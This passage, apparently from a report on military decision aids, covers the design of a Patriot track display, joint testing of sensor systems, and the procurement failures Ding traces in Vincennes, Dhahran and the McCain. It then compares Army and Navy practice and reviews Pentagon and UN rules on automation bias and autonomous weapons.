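| Time | A bar showing how long an interceptor could still reach the object | TADMUS crews with such bars were more likely to defend the ship in time |
| Threat grade | "Possible threat" | Alarms with three steps worked better than on-or-off ones in some experiments |
| Evidence | For: fast, heading for the runway. Against: on the route for returning jets. Missing: IFF reply | Reasons helped Mercado's participants to accept right advice and reject wrong advice |
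| Main doubt | "IFF may be missing friendly jets" | Stating specific doubts raised the rejection of wrong advice from 67% to 81% |
| Sources | "IFF: 5 of 9 known friendly aircraft answering. Data link: last message 4 seconds ago" | Gettysburg's watch team did not know about its IFF fault |

Movement, firing mode, time and threat grade go in the top row, because the TADMUS officers mostly used the top half of their display and preferred information they could take in quickly. Selecting the track here also highlights it on the map, because the officers asked for that link after using a prototype without it.

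The panel lists each piece of evidence under the sensor it came from. If the battery's radar supplied both the speed and the heading, they share one line, along with any report from a neighbouring battery based on the same radar. Otherwise the officer might count one observation three times. The missing IFF reply has its own line, and the panel shows if the software has already used it to choose the threat grade.

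The panel does not show a percentage for the aid's overall confidence, because similar labels did not help the students. The officer does not have to give a judgement first, because no result here shows that the benefit would justify the extra seconds. The panel also has no paragraphs of generated text.

The threat grade is the least certain part of this panel. An officer who saw "possible threat" many times a night might start to ignore it, as the pilots did with low-confidence advice. The TADMUS officers wanted to override the software's threat assessment when they disagreed with it. This panel allows that, but keeps the software's grade visible beside the officer's own so the next watch can see that they differ.

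The layout stays the same during a raid, so with 15 seconds left the officer can read the top row and glance at the main doubt in its usual place. Hiding the lower rows would save some reading, but the officer would then have to work out what had changed, and the line about the IFF might be missing when it was needed.

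## Training, testing and rules for using several systems together

Even a well-designed track panel could mislead a Patriot crew if its makers tested it only with good data. Suppose the IFF engineers test their equipment with a working data link, because a crew can use the link to identify an aircraft that doesn't reply. The data link engineers test theirs with working IFF for the same reason, and both systems pass. If jamming then cuts the link while the IFF is faulty, the crew can't rely on either system, a situation that no test covered.

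Systems used together can also mislead a crew when none of them has failed. If red means "hostile" on one screen and "signal lost" on the next, each screen may be clear on its own, but an officer looking from one to the other under pressure could confuse the two meanings.

### Ten sources, 1,024 situations

Testers can't try every combination. Suppose a crew depends on ten sources, such as radars, IFF and a data link, and each is either working or failed. The number of possible situations is:

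2¹⁰ = 1,024

Ten sources that can each be either working or down give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. At an hour each, one crew would need about 26 weeks of 40 hours to test them all. If a source can also be running but wrong, as the IFF on USS Gettysburg was, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations, which would take about 28 years to test at the same rate.

A reasonable selection of situations is the one in which all ten sources work, the ten in which one has failed and the 45 in which two have failed. If each source fails 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, these 56 situations cover almost 99 per cent of a crew's time on duty.

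Failures often share a cause. Jamming can cut off satellite navigation, the data link and the radio at the same time, and USS Gettysburg had trouble with its radar coverage, IFF and data link on the same evening. Testers therefore need to list the likely shared causes and test each one, even if that means five failures at once.

Testing software without a crew is cheaper. Six well-chosen runs can test every pair of the ten sources in all four combinations of working and failed. All ten sources work in one run, and six of them fail in each of the other five. These runs are good for finding programs that crash when two inputs disappear, but they are a poor guide to how people would cope with more ordinary faults.

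A set of test runs with no fatal mistakes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If crews make a fatal mistake in one run out of 20 on average, there is still a 6 per cent chance that 56 runs will pass without one (0.95⁵⁶ ≈ 0.06).

### What a joint test has to include

Tests should use ordinary crews, because developers know too much about how the system should behave. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to keep it stable, but did not explain the change well to pilots. The software acted when it should not have on three flights. Two crashed, killing 346 people, and the third narrowly avoided crashing. The pilots responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger.

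The workload in a test has to be as heavy as in a real raid, because a one-third increase in work can multiply delays. Most tracks should be harmless, because a test full of enemies rewards crews for shooting. Crews also should not know what is coming. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes how congressional auditors criticised the Navy's Aegis tests for being predictable. Threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft left the test range shortly before an attack, so crews could roughly work out its timing, direction and type. The auditors published their report three weeks after USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, but they had finished their interviews months earlier, so hindsight did not shape their criticism.

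During the test, some sources should fail without warning, and others should work intermittently or contradict each other. Testers should count wrong shots and missed threats, and also record how long the crew takes to notice each fault and what the crew does until then.

Software updates could make test results out of date almost as soon as the testers had them. If each of ten systems gets four updates a year, one of them changes about every nine days, and the 56 one-hour runs would take seven working days. A more realistic plan is to replay recorded tracks through all ten systems after every update, and to bring crews back at fixed intervals or whenever an update changes what they see.

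MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Checking the code is not enough, however, because a reviewer who reads one program carefully can still miss its effect on another. Testing is harder still for a model that keeps learning after it enters service. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that such a model's certification may become unreliable when the model meets conditions that the test did not include.

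The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. A crew that knows each of its aids has passed its tests may therefore trust them in combinations that nobody has tried.

### Why known faults reach the crew

A joint test held just before a system enters service may reveal a fault too late to fix cheaply. Ding blames the way the US military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it near the end. He argues that this produces confusing screens and leaves developers unaware of how crews will really work. When users point out a danger, changing the design may cost too much.

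Aegis is one of his examples. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he pressed for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up shouting at his boss about it. He recalls that after RCA sent the Navy its requirements document, the Navy responded with one meeting that lasted a few hours. Aegis entered service without the display, and in 1988 the crew of Vincennes thought a climbing airliner was descending.

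Ding's clearest case is a missile that Patriot failed to stop. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot's software measured time slightly wrongly, and the error grew for as long as the computer ran. Congressional auditors later calculated how far this moved the area in which the radar looked for an incoming missile:

| Time since the last restart | Shift in the search area |
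|---|---|
| 8 hours | 55 metres |
| 20 hours | 137 metres, enough to lose the missile |
| 100 hours | 687 metres |

A test lasting one working day would not have revealed the danger. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction. They could have asked a crew how long the computer ran between restarts, but they did not expect such long runs and so did not treat the problem as urgent.

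Sailors also had useful knowledge about the bridge controls on USS John S. McCain. Ding reports that operators regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The team that modernised the controls had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in designing equipment for people.

His counterexample is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The unit develops software in short cycles and gets comments from users throughout. When the planning tool began to fail because there were so many flights, the team made several fixes within 12 hours, with advice from people in the air operations centre. The operation flew out more than 120,000 people.

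### Two older explanations

Ding argues against two established theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody predicted, and so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. In 1979, for example, US missile-warning computers received data from a training tape during a brief circuit failure, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

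Researchers who study high reliability organisations are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which have good safety records despite dangerous equipment. They attribute these records to experienced staff, a habit of learning from mistakes and a willingness to let junior experts act without waiting for permission.

Ding accepts that both theories explain part of what happened. The false track that led to the F/A-18 being shot down in 2003 was the kind of surprise that normal accidents theory predicts. But Patriot's weakness at identifying friendly aircraft had already shown up in exercises, and a missing altitude trend is not a surprise either. He also argues that even an excellent, experienced crew has little chance of overriding a wrong label when it has a minute and no better information. The captain of the McCain coped with a system he did not fully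 understand by running it in backup mode, which made the accidental transfer of steering possible.

The three explanations are compatible, and Ding's is probably the most useful to someone about to buy a new system, but it is hard to say how much of the danger it explains. He examines three sets of accidents and one success, all American. The Kabul operation lasted only 17 days, and a planning error there would have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport rather than shot it down. The US military also bought many other systems by the waterfall method, and most have not caused a disaster. A stronger test would compare accident rates between similar systems with and without early user involvement.

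Early user feedback may also miss problems between systems. A crew could help design an excellent Patriot console and data link display, and still find that red means different things on each. To catch this early, the crew would have to try early versions of both together.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Patriot and Aegis can both identify and engage a target automatically, and both let a person stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues (2024) compared how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis. The comparison is a rough test of how much an organisation can do to reduce the risks of automation.

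| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Crews became used to trusting the system and engaging early | Several qualified sailors took part |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that IFF might not be working |
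| Mistaken shootings | Two friendly jets in 2003 | An airliner in 1988 and a friendly jet in 2024 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk, and they wrote before Gettysburg fired at the two F/A-18s.

The Gettysburg findings weaken the contrast between the Army and the Navy. The watch team wrongly believed that its equipment was working, which resembles the over-reliance that Kahn and colleagues found in the Army. The Navy's old manual had the same weakness. It advised sailors who got no correct IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact, but if time was short, even sailors who knew that IFF could fail were told that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

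The two cases still differ somewhat, because Patriot labelled the Tornado as a missile and the crew accepted the label, while Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown" and people decided that they were missiles. Putting people in charge may protect a crew against a wrong label, but it helps much less when information is missing and nobody realises it. The comparison also relies on a manual from 1991 and an incident from 2024, and Navy practice may have changed in between. Nobody has published the figures needed to say which service makes fewer mistakes per aircraft tracked.

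### Practising with broken equipment

People who rarely see a system fail get little practice at managing without it. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Meanwhile, so many alerts went off that it was very hard to tell what was happening, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Kahn and colleagues note the concern after the accident that automation had eroded pilots' skills by making them too dependent on it.

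A military crew gets little practice at handling serious faults in any of its aids, because such faults are rare. Suppose a serious fault in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system appears in one watch out of 200. A sailor who stands two watches a day would meet it about once in 100 days, possibly during an attack. Instructors could put such a fault into one exercise in ten, so that the crew sees it several times before it deploys.

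If IFF fails in every exercise, crews may learn to dismiss a missing reply even when the object is a real missile. Instructors should mix faults with simulated threats that also give no reply, and tell crews that faults are more common in training than at sea. They should sometimes start a fault just before a change of watch to see whether the outgoing team mentions it.

Units may not have time for this training, as Gettysburg's shortened exercise shows. But before 2003, teaching Patriot crews about the misclassifications already found in tests would have taken little effort compared with redesigning the software.

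### What the rules require

The Pentagon's rules are strictest for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires training, realistic tests and further testing after changes. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials who review new weapons and a working group to help them, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

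The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so many decision aids seem to fall outside it. It probably covers software that ranks targets inside a missile battery but not a separate program that proposes targets to a headquarters, even though that program's mistakes can be passed on to the same missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and strikes as a weapon system, which would bring such programs under the directive.

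The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update by early September that could settle the question, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by late November.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | Understandable interfaces, trained operators, realistic tests | Binds the Pentagon |
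| MIL-STD-1472 | Military equipment in general | Detailed design criteria for displays, controls and alarms | Binds a supplier if the contract includes it |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI, including decision aids | Testing throughout a system's life, and training that reduces automation bias | None |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | Realistic simulations, operator training and steps against automation bias | None |

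MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human-engineering standard, is the most useful of these for someone designing a screen, but it does not guarantee a good design. Ding writes that replacing McCain's mechanical throttles with touch screens conflicted with Pentagon standards, and the Navy bought the touch screens anyway.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing decision aids. Its definition of military AI explicitly includes systems that support decisions. Governments that endorse it say they will train users to understand what a system can and cannot do, but nobody can enforce this commitment.

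The UN texts come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the expert group wrote that operators must receive adequate training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's draft two years later, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, added measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

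The group's final report in September 2026 was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, and that the report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Operators can hardly know how far to trust a system that lacks some of these qualities. Human Rights Watch does not list automation bias among the deletions, but this is only weak evidence that the final report still mentions it. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

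None of these four texts is mainly about one person using several separately purchased aids. A supplier could meet the requirements for each aid and still leave the crew to find out how the aids work together.

### Fewer testers and faster purchases

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and it expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

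The Army, Navy and Air Force still test their own equipment. But a crew's aids often come from different programmes, and the manager of each has little reason to pay for a test of the combination. DOT&E covers all the services and is better placed to insist on one, so the cut to its staff may harm joint testing more than tests of single systems. However, DOT&E had its full staff when Patriot shot down the Tornado and when Gettysburg sailed with faulty IFF.

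Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the White House memorandum of June 2026 as more careful than the administration's approach in 2025, while EPIC (2026), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, sees it as less careful. The memorandum speeds up the adoption of AI but also requires a yearly review of the weapons directive.

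Trump's memo on military AI also stops AI companies from withdrawing a deployed model on their own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This protects a crew from suddenly losing an aid during an operation, but a company that discovers a serious fault would have to persuade the Pentagon to switch the model off.

The strongest argument for moving faster is that the enemy is also moving faster. In a 30 September speech reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He announced plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. The project behind it will also test a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, according to National Law Review's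 *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This is close to what Ding recommends, and it could get crews' complaints to developers while a design is still easy to change.

Jack Shanahan, the former director of Project Maven, warned after the June memorandum that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to Puresource News, a little-known website. Involving users early does not answer his objection, because users who help build a system may become too attached to it to judge it fairly. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, which could leave testers answering to the commander who wants the equipment.

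The project's leaders say that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a poor substitute for a joint test, despite its realism, because crews often never learn whether a track was hostile, and apparent success can hide a weakness, as it did with Patriot after 1991. Exercises could serve as joint tests if they included failed sources and ordinary crews. The leaders did not say in their letter of 19 October when operational testing would begin.
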